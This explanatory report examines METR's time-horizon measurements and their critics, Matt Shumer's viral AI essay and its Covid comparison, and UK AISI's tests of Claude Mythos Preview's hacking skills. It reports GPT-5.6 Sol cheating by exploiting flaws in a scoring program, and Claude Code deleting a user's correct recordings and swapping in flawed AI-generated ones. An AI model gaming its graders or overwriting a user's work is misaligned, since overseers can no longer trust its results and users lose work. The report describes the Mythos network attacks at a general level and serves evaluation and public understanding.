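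METR's tasks are nearly all software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, but others assume that the horizon applies to every job. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at seeing what was on the screen. In an example Epoch AI gives from the same period, the best systems scored a little over 40% on a benchmark of simple computer tasks that took humans about 112 seconds. The January note puts one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

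Even for programmers, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of their work. METR timed people who were new to each task, whereas employees know their own projects. Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity matters on some real changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. This may help explain why AI slowed down the experienced programmers in METR's 2025 trial, who knew their projects very well.

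Readers can also easily forget that the usual chart shows a 50% success rate. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, labels the curve correctly but then describes it as the length of software work that AI can complete "reliably". Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* similarly refers to "the longest task that the model can complete". A model fails half the tasks at its horizon, and the curve for Opus 4.5 predicts that it also fails one in five tasks that take a person 27 minutes.

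Retrying doesn't always help, because a model can fail the same task every time. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who doesn't know which kind of task they have must check the work. A comment on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* says this unreliability is fine for a researcher who reviews every result and keeps the good ones, but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers. The January note similarly says that some work isn't worth automating below a 98% success rate, and that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over.

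Finally, readers treat the chart's points as far more precise than they are. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note says its author has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. So it makes little sense to announce that one model has overtaken another by 10%.

### What the critics say and how METR replies

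Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Real work involves other people, limited resources, mistakes that are hard to undo, and results that someone has to judge. METR's tasks mostly leave these out, because a computer has to be able to score them. The line could therefore rise steeply even if AI improves very slowly at the work employers pay for. The objection also applies to the 80% figures, which come from the same tasks.

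METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real ones. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a novel problem, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. But models improved at a similar rate on the tidier and messier halves. This is decent evidence against Witkin's conclusion, but it is limited because even the messier half consisted of tasks that a computer could score.

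The January note also concedes that companies can train a model on anything a computer can grade. To avoid overestimating what AI can do in real work, METR would therefore have to invent gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones companies use for training, which is hard for a nonprofit with about 30 staff.

Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. Most of the people METR timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR admits that engineers at AI companies would have been faster, and that it rarely had more than a few timings for a task. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the expanded set that take at least eight hours.

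METR replies that its tasks range in length over a factor of about 10,000, so errors in individual times hardly affect the slope. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR had systematically timed unusually fast or slow people. METR also ignored the time people spent on failed attempts, and counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

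But neither analysis can rule out an error that grows with the length of the task. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, for example, the slope could be wrong. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a related worry that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, since most of the long tasks have only estimated times. The long-run trend therefore has much better support than the claim that it has recently accelerated.

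Marcus objects to measuring difficulty in human time at all. A task can take a person a long time because it is tedious rather than hard, and things that people do instantly can be hard for a machine. One METR task he cites, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, took human experts nearly 24 hours and came with a 3,000-word specification.

On METR's tasks, the time a human needs predicts AI success fairly well. A straight line against the logarithm of human time explains about 80% of the variation in models' average success. Human time works less well elsewhere. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly track the hours they take, had no correlation with a model's success on them. The January note's author still doesn't know why. Marcus therefore seems right that human time isn't a general measure of difficulty for AI, but it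 can still be useful for the kind of task METR chose.

METR chose the 50% success threshold mainly because the data are best at that level. Estimating a 50% horizon requires only a mix of successes and failures, while estimating a horizon at a high success rate requires hundreds of very short, faultless tasks. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. METR expects a 99% horizon would show a similar trend if anyone could measure it.

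### When the tasks ran out

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026, it was running short of tasks that models failed. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, released two months before, but Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical accident. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called its expanded task set "nearly saturated". In March, it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

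In May METR gave the early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", and noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A reader who sees Mythos plotted a little above Opus 4.6 therefore can't tell whether the true gap is small or very large. METR also had no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 at that point, and warned readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the best models.

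Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol created a different problem in June. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR normally searches for suspicious runs with software and by hand, and then several people decide how to score them. For Sol, METR published three time-horizon estimates, each based on a different way of scoring the cheating, and warned that they weren't robust.

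How cheating is scored matters because the curve is so shallow. With the slope of Opus 4.5's curve, raising the success rate on five-hour tasks from 50% to 60% doubles the time horizon. If one run in ten involves cheating, counting those runs as successes instead of failures could therefore double the model's measured time horizon. There are arguments for both choices, since a run with cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly.

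Without firm measurements for the newest models, people began to estimate their horizons from other data. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and among the models METR had tested, a five-point rise on that index roughly matched a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume that the same relationship holds for longer tasks, where METR couldn't check it.

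Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared this kind of extrapolation with figures from inside two AI companies in November 2026. He calculates that AI could do real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Horizons extrapolated from the chart were 41 and 33 times as long. He also argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

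This gap is partly to be expected, because company researchers know their own projects and METR's contractors didn't. The gap also looks smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer, and dividing Mythos's 16 hours by those factors gives roughly one to three hours, which is close to OpenAI's range. But agents in October were presumably better than Mythos had been in spring, so familiarity with the project probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

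OpenAI's figures don't clearly show slow progress, either. Its agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, and on 35% of the four-to-eight-hour ones in October. They did better on tasks twice as long, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Naam's claim concerns a higher success rate and a shorter period, so it could still be true. The figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and its researchers may have given the agents different work as the tools improved. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for some kinds of programming.

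METR published a new set of results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* is the shortened title of a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added far longer tasks, as well as more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

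Models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but thought researchers had much more work to do. These tasks partly address Witkin's objection, but they create a new source of disagreement because people have to decide what counts as a useful evaluation or a good reading of an argument.

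## "Something Big Is Happening" and the comparison with February 2020

In February 2026, METR's chart reached a much wider audience through a viral essay by Matt Shumer, the head of OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing tool called HyperWrite. Shumer published "Something Big Is Happening" on his website on 9 February, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening' Went Viral*, and posted it on X the next day. He asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd, and to remember how everything had changed about three weeks later. He thought AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase and would be much bigger than Covid.

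### What Shumer claimed

Most of Shumer's evidence came from his own work. Fortune's shortened version of his piece, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), describes how he tells an AI what app he wants, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished work. He writes that the AI produces tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it and fixes the faults it finds, and that the result is "usually perfect". The blog post *Something Big Is Happening* (robertyjlai, 2026) quotes passages in Chinese in which he credits two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both had been public for only four days when he published.

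Shumer also cited conversations with lawyers, including the managing partner of a large firm who used AI for hours every day, compared it to having a team of associates, and expected it to do most of his own work before long. METR's chart was Shumer's main evidence from systematic testing.

He concluded that no job done on a computer was safe in the medium term. He cited a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and added that the capability for massive disruption could arrive by the end of 2026. In the original essay, he also wrote that the change would probably come sooner than one to five years. Fortune's readers saw the vaguer phrase "more disruption, and soon" instead.

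### How far it spread, and what he stood to gain

*Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the post received 55 million views in 24 hours. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) reported that X showed 73 million by the morning of 12 February, but cautioned that X's figures aren't always reliable. The count had reached 87 million by 25 June, so about five-sixths of the views came in the first two days.

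Pavón wrote in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that people had read the essay over 70 million times, but a view doesn't mean that someone read it. A large audience also doesn't make an argument stronger. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence that drew over 100 million views. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023.

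Shumer stood to gain if people believed him. He runs an AI company and invests in others, and he told readers to follow him on X to learn which model was best. He also told them to pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT. Those aren't his products, but his business does better if people think AI is essential. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* describes an early argument over whether the essay was an advertisement. Marcus's *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* adds that Shumer had once made big claims about his own model that others couldn't reproduce. This is a good reason to want evidence beyond his word, but it doesn't show that his apps failed to work.

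### How good the evidence was

Marcus objects that Shumer gave no data on how often the AI made mistakes. He also says Shumer cited METR's chart without mentioning that it uses a 50% success threshold and covers mainly coding. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 would succeed about half the time on tasks that take human experts about 12 hours. Most programmers would need weeks or months to write tens of thousands of lines of code, and on METR's curve the model should fail most tasks of that length. Either Shumer's apps were easier than METR's long tasks or he applied a looser standard than METR's automated scoring. Both are plausible, since he was building apps from scratch and only had to satisfy himself.

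Other users had worse experiences. Marcus cites the journalist Kelsey Piper, who is often optimistic about AI but found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted her correct recordings of English sounds and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all slightly wrong. Marcus also notes that Shumer left out METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, though that trial used older tools. Marcus does agree that something had changed and that people could now leave the newest systems to work alone for longer.

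Shumer is therefore more convincing about programming than about law, finance and medicine, where he relied on a few conversations. As Karpathy argued two months later, AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answers, and there is no automatic test for a contract.

Some of Shumer's critics also used anecdotes, which are no better than his as evidence of what AI can usually do. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, accuse Shumer of spreading gloom and answer with hopeful stories, such as one about a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and find experts.

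### The arithmetic of seven doublings

The comparison with February 2020 relies on two similarities between AI and Covid. Something that doubles at a steady rate looks harmless until shortly before it dominates, and informed people notice it first.

Many people in technology have strong memories of 2020. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2020) apologised at the end of March to a friend who had emailed him on 4 February and whose parents now both had Covid. He regretted that fear of ridicule had kept him from properly warning his friends about the virus's exponential growth. Non-experts had noticed the virus too, and some shops in North American cities had sold out of face masks in January.

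Infections and AI time horizons double at very different speeds. If infections double every three days, a reasonable assumption for a fast early outbreak, they double seven times in three weeks, so 1,000 infections become 128,000. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts the doubling time for AI time horizons at about four months on the 2024–25 trend. At that rate, seven doublings take about 28 months, from February 2026 to June 2028. The table adds METR's fastest and slowest rates from January 2026.

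| Doubling time | Growth in three weeks | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days (infections, assumed) | 128 times | 3 weeks |
| 89 days (AI models since 2024) | 18% | 20 months |
| 4 months (2024–25 trend) | 13% | 28 months |
| 196 days (AI models since 2019) | 8% | 45 months |

The doubling time also determines how long people have to react. If someone notices a growing quantity when it is an eighth of its final size, three doublings remain. That leaves nine days if it doubles every three days, and a year if it doubles every four months.

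A year isn't very long for a parliament or a large company, and over 28 months the time horizon would still double seven times, from 12 hours to 1,536 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide (5 to 66 hours), so the result could be anything from four months to four years of work. Anyone who expected AI to change the world in three weeks was wrong about the speed, but concluding that nothing much would happen by 2028 would require a reason why the trend should stop.

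### Infections and task lengths

An infection is itself a harm, so if the virus and the treatment stay the same, 128 times as many infections mean roughly 128 times as many sick people, and hospitals have limited beds. An increase in the length of tasks a model can complete harms nobody until someone uses the model. Even then, a model might progress from 12-hour tasks to 24-hour ones without any firm changing its staff, or it might become reliable enough to replace a whole department.

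The causes of growth also differ. Infections double because each infected person infects others. Time horizons have grown because companies spent more on computing power and research, which they could cut back. Shumer argues in response that AI now helps build the next AI, which would make its growth self-reinforcing, like an epidemic's. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, checked the OpenAI statement behind this and found the quotation accurate. She reads it as describing AI that helps human researchers with parts of the work, such as debugging, which is much less than a model building its successor alone.

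In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan objects to the comparison on mathematical grounds. Covid infections followed a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off as the virus runs out of people to infect. He accepts that AI is growing exponentially, but expects its effects on society to arrive as a series of logistic curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. The virus did have to slow down eventually, but the early growth under way in February 2020 was enough to cause a disaster. Time horizons have no obvious ceiling like the number of people on Earth, so AI could be more worrying than Shumer's comparison suggests.

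### Who has to agree

The most common objection is that a virus spreads without anyone choosing to adopt it. Pavón calls Covid "indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing and liability rules. Il Sole 24 Ore's *'Something big is happening on Ai, like Covid'. The post goes viral* reports that sceptics also expect slower adoption in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare.

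Weeks, who directs AI communications at the insurer Manulife, gives the example of the bank Morgan Stanley, which began testing an AI assistant for its financial advisers in 2021 and finished introducing it 24 months later, in 2023. If time horizons double every four months, they double six times in 24 months. A bank that took as long now could finish when the best models had time horizons 64 times as long as that of the model it started with. Slow adoption delays the effects of AI, but it could also let unused capability build up, which firms would then adopt quickly once one of them showed how.

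The objection also applies more to firms, which can decline to buy AI, than to their employees, who can't stop an employer from buying it or a competitor from doing the same work more cheaply. Weeks cites OECD estimates of 12 to 24 months for disruption in fields such as software and customer service, three to five years in finance and legal research, and five to ten years or more in healthcare and education. The first two ranges fall largely within the one to five years that Shumer quoted. Weeks and Shumer disagree more about what will happen to the workers. Weeks expects AI to take over parts of most jobs while people remain responsible for the results.

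Coogan adds that anyone could catch Covid, whereas AI threatens some jobs far more than others. Patients still want a human surgeon to operate on them, and parents won't leave their children with a humanoid robot. One of his readers called AI "reverse COVID", because people who work with their hands and face to face have the least to fear.

### The defence that it was only a warning

Shumer replied to critics with a smaller claim. In Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*, he says he didn't write the essay to scare people, and that even a small chance of such a future gives people a right to know and prepare. In an interview excerpted in Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*, he says that even a 20% chance would justify the warning. He had been thinking of his father, a lawyer a few years from retirement.

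On this reading, the analogy is about how people respond to warnings. People in 2020 dismissed one because it sounded strange, and people in 2026 might do the same, even if AI spreads far more slowly than a virus. That is reasonable, and the slower spread strengthens the argument because it leaves more time to act on a warning. Shumer was also right that many people judge AI by old or free models. However, he wrote that people in technology were "not making predictions" but describing what had already happened to them, so he did not present the essay as a warning about a 20% risk.

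### What he told people to do

Shumer recommended paying for the best model, using it for real work and experimenting for an hour a day. He also suggested building up savings and avoiding new debt. An hour a day for six months is about 180 hours. If the chance of disruption is 20%, that time is well spent only if it would prevent losses worth more than 900 hours of work, or between five and six months full-time, when disruption comes. This might be a good bet for a young accountant, but only if practice actually protects people. Shumer himself gives reasons to doubt that it does, writing that AI will also improve at whatever people retrain for and that the advantage of being early will disappear once everyone has caught up.

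He says little about the harm his advice could do if he is wrong. His advice to save money is useful whether or not AI takes someone's job, but he also tells parents to rethink the path of good grades, a good college and a stable profession. A student who gives up a law degree because of a false alarm could lose a career. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the American think tank CSIS, puts AI at the end of a long list of failed predictions, including famine in the 1960s and a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions. It counts the pandemic prediction as wrong because Covid killed 7 million people over three years. The predicted death toll was too high, but people who prepared for a pandemic because of it would still have benefited.

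Some readers also disagree with Shumer about what went wrong in 2020. He recalls people ignoring a warning, but The Cannon Online describes a panic that made them obey bad advice. Chilson and Frazier likewise think much of the behaviour was badly suited even to a real pandemic. These readers see the comparison as a reason to distrust Shumer.

The largest omission is the role of government. No household could have built hospital capacity or developed a vaccine in 2020, and no worker can set up unemployment insurance for a whole profession. If half of entry-level office jobs disappeared, practice with chatbots would mainly affect who got the remaining ones. Chilson and Frazier propose policies to speed up AI adoption, including a tax credit for training workers to use AI and state laws that limit restrictions on its use, but these would do little for people who lost their jobs because of that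 adoption.

### How the forecasts have fared

Shumer's most testable claim is that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. OpenAI's own figures show that he was clearly wrong about research tasks of two to four hours. Its agents doubled their success rate on these tasks between March and October 2026 but still failed on more than half of them. He was roughly right about ARC Prize's games, where progress was much faster and scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

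His claim that the capability for massive disruption could arrive by the end of 2026 is too vague to test. METR's November results showed fast gains on some tasks and poor work on those that required judgment, which is consistent with either side's view.

The forecast about jobs can't be checked yet, because one to five years from the essay means February 2027 to February 2031. Coogan pointed out that American employers had added 130,000 jobs in January 2026, twice what economists expected, but that was before the release of the two models that impressed Shumer. The adoption figures that Weeks quotes are also only a baseline. She reports that 14% of workers used generative AI every day. She also cites a 2026 survey of chief executives by the consultancy PwC, in which 56% of companies investing in AI saw no return, and 12% had both raised revenue and cut costs. Low returns could mean that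 AI isn't very useful, or that most firms had barely begun to use it, since only about a fifth were applying it extensively to their main business.

Total employment would be a poor test even in 2027, because hiring by hospitals can offset cuts at law firms. A better test would compare the hiring of new graduates in law, finance and programming with hiring in jobs that AI can't yet do. Amodei's forecast was about entry-level office work, so the effects should appear there first.

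## Claude Mythos Preview: the developer's claim, the government test and the response

Shumer's readers had to take his word for what AI had built on his computer. On 7 April 2026, two months after his essay, Anthropic made a more specific claim about a model that almost nobody outside the company could try. It said Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned bank chiefs about the model the same day. UK AISI published an independent test within about a week, so it is possible to separate what officials did on Anthropic's word from what they did after the test.

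### What Anthropic claimed

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three examples that developers had since fixed. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the third example, Mythos combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

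Outsiders couldn't check most of the other findings, because publishing a flaw before it was fixed would help attackers. For many of these findings, Anthropic released a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that would let it prove later that it had known the details in April. According to Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, reporters at Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic had extrapolated the total from fewer than 200 reports reviewed by hand.

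Anthropic didn't plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million of free use between them. It wanted to fix as many flaws as possible before other models had the same skills. Willison (2026) sided with the company on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. *That Mythos Moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that others called the announcement fear-based marketing. The announcement made Anthropic's product look powerful, but the company also gave up the revenue from a general release, so its incentives were mixed.

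### What officials did before the test

| Date in 2026 | Event | UK AISI results published by then |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; US Treasury and Federal Reserve warn bank chiefs | None |
| 10 April | Canadian officials and banks meet about cyber risks | None |
| By 14 April | UK AISI publishes its first test | First test |
| Week of 13 April | Finance ministers and central bankers discuss Mythos at the IMF and World Bank meetings | First test |
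| May | UK AISI publishes results for a newer version | Both tests |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on frontier models and cybersecurity | Both tests |
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models | Both tests |
| 26 June | US government lets selected American organisations use one of them | Both tests |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the restrictions | Both tests |

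On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to make sure the banks were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) broke the story. The meeting was held at short notice, but many of the executives were already in Washington for another event.

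A source told Reuters that Anthropic had briefed senior US officials before the launch, so they weren't relying only on a press release (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). They may also have had private evidence. But the briefing came from the developer, and nobody had published an independent evaluation.

That Friday the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had mentioned talks with officials but presented the restriction as its own decision. The Bank of Canada and the country's finance ministry and large banks met the same day. In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury, the financial regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre began urgent discussions.

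Acting this early was reasonable because the measures would have done little harm if Anthropic had exaggerated. The banks would have lost an afternoon and done some security work that they probably needed to do anyway. A ban or a licensing rule would have needed better evidence.

### What UK AISI tested

UK AISI had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test.

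The first kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data, the flag. Each challenge tests a narrow skill. UK AISI averaged five runs per model and allowed up to 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, on the hardest challenges. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert level. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level.

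A real attack takes many steps in a row, across several computers, so UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

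Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that Mythos was still improving at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its scores.

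UK AISI concluded that Mythos can attack at least small, weakly defended business networks by itself, once someone has given it access and told it to attack. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The simulated networks had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that real companies use, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms.

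The test therefore supported Anthropic's claim that the model could carry out long attacks without human help. It didn't cover the other main claim, that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in real software.

### How much ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts don't mean that the model succeeds 30% of the time. A common way to find the range of true rates that fit such a result is the Wilson interval:

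(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed success rate (0.3), *n* is the number of attempts (10), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is (0.49 ± 0.34) / 1.38, or roughly 11% to 60%. A model with a true success rate of 60% would succeed three times or fewer in about 1 in 18 sets of ten attempts, and a model with a true rate of 11% would succeed three times or more in about 1 in 11 sets.

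In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table uses the same formula for each result on "The Last Ones".

| Model | Finished | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
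| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

The ranges overlap a lot. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos were equally likely to finish, and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would belong to Mythos about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos and 16 for Opus 4.6, is better evidence that Mythos was ahead because it takes every attempt into account.

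The rise from three successes to six could also be luck. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better nearly one time in five. But it also solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so it was probably stronger.

Ten attempts are enough to show whether the model can finish at all, and an attacker may need only one success. Even if the true success rate were 11%, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders before the next one.

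Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's partners received the stronger version on 7 April, so the first test apparently underestimated the model the partners were already using. METR's time-horizon estimate was also for an early version.

### The same report as confirmation and deflation

Commentators who read UK AISI's first report came to opposite conclusions. The law firm CMS compared Mythos with the previous model in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, writing that the institute "confirms" that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks and that its result of 22 steps "trounces" the 16 of Opus 4.6. Quinn, who compared Mythos with a doomsday scenario, reported the same figures under a headline asking whether it was as dangerous as claimed, and wrote that it "only" finished three times in ten.

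Several accounts also changed what UK AISI had found:

- CMS quoted the passage about multi-stage attacks without the first half of the sentence, which explains that these were controlled tests in which the testers told the model to attack and gave it network access.
- The security company Airbus Protect (2026) called the report "a warning disguised as a milestone" and described it as a test of "real-world cyber capabilities", although the network was simulated and undefended.
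- Quinn wrote that no AI had completed expert-level challenges before, when other models had been completing some of them since April 2025.
- The American Bazaar reported that the researchers had suggested Mythos was not dramatically better than "Opus 4". They had compared it with the later Opus 4.6 and called the improvement on multi-step attacks "significant".
- Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* has a balanced headline, but the article told readers that Mythos can't reliably attack hardened networks. UK AISI had said it didn't know.

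Stephenson Harwood came closest to an accurate reading, saying that the test confirmed some of Anthropic's claims and "debunked extreme fears". But "debunked" is too strong, because the test had no defenders and so can't rule out that the model would succeed against them. Enthusiasts and sceptics both mishandled the caveats. Some left them out, and others assumed the model lacked an ability that UK AISI hadn't tested.

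### The sceptics' case

The best-known dismissal came from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," he wrote on X, as quoted in Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was replying to a post by AISLE, a startup that sells AI security tools. The study behind the post, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports that AISLE gave small, cheap, openly available models the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, and that the models "recovered much of the same analysis". Fort argues that the system security experts build around a model matters most.

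The finding spread widely. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported it as evidence that Anthropic's model was less special than claimed. Gary Marcus and the security expert Bruce Schneier were among those who quoted the study, according to *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, an essay reviewing the sceptics' arguments. Others pointed out that OpenAI had also held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous.

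The replies focused on how much help the models had received. AISLE had picked out the relevant code for them, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. A commenter on the forum post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that the small models flagged all 18 flawed samples but also 12 of 18 sound ones. If that rate held in a program with 3,000 functions and one real flaw, the models would raise about 2,000 false alarms.

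Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products, tried a fairer comparison. Its *Needles and haystacks* describes giving existing models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a search closer to the one Mythos had faced. None found the vulnerability correctly. They came closer when Semgrep narrowed the search to the one function that contained the flaw, but they found it reliably only when the instructions described how the flaw worked. AISLE and Semgrep both have products to sell, but Semgrep's test is closer to what a defender or an attacker would have to do.

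A second argument was that the improvement was ordinary. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport notes that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, and calls this "solid incremental progress". The benchmark appears to be CyberGym. Epoch AI later used a CyberGym score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which makes the gap smaller. But Epoch AI thinks the benchmark was essentially saturated, so similar scores could hide a large difference in ability.

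Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure skill at building exploits. By this measure, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people had concluded that the two models were equal because they had seen scores for the early version of Mythos.

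Distinguishing between finding flaws and exploiting them resolves much of the dispute. AISLE's study was mainly about recognising vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the company was most worried by Mythos's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and link these together. A small model's success in recognising a flaw that someone has pointed out to it is little evidence against that ability. The sceptics' focus on discovery was partly understandable, though, because Anthropic's announcement had emphasised the thousands of flaws Mythos had found.

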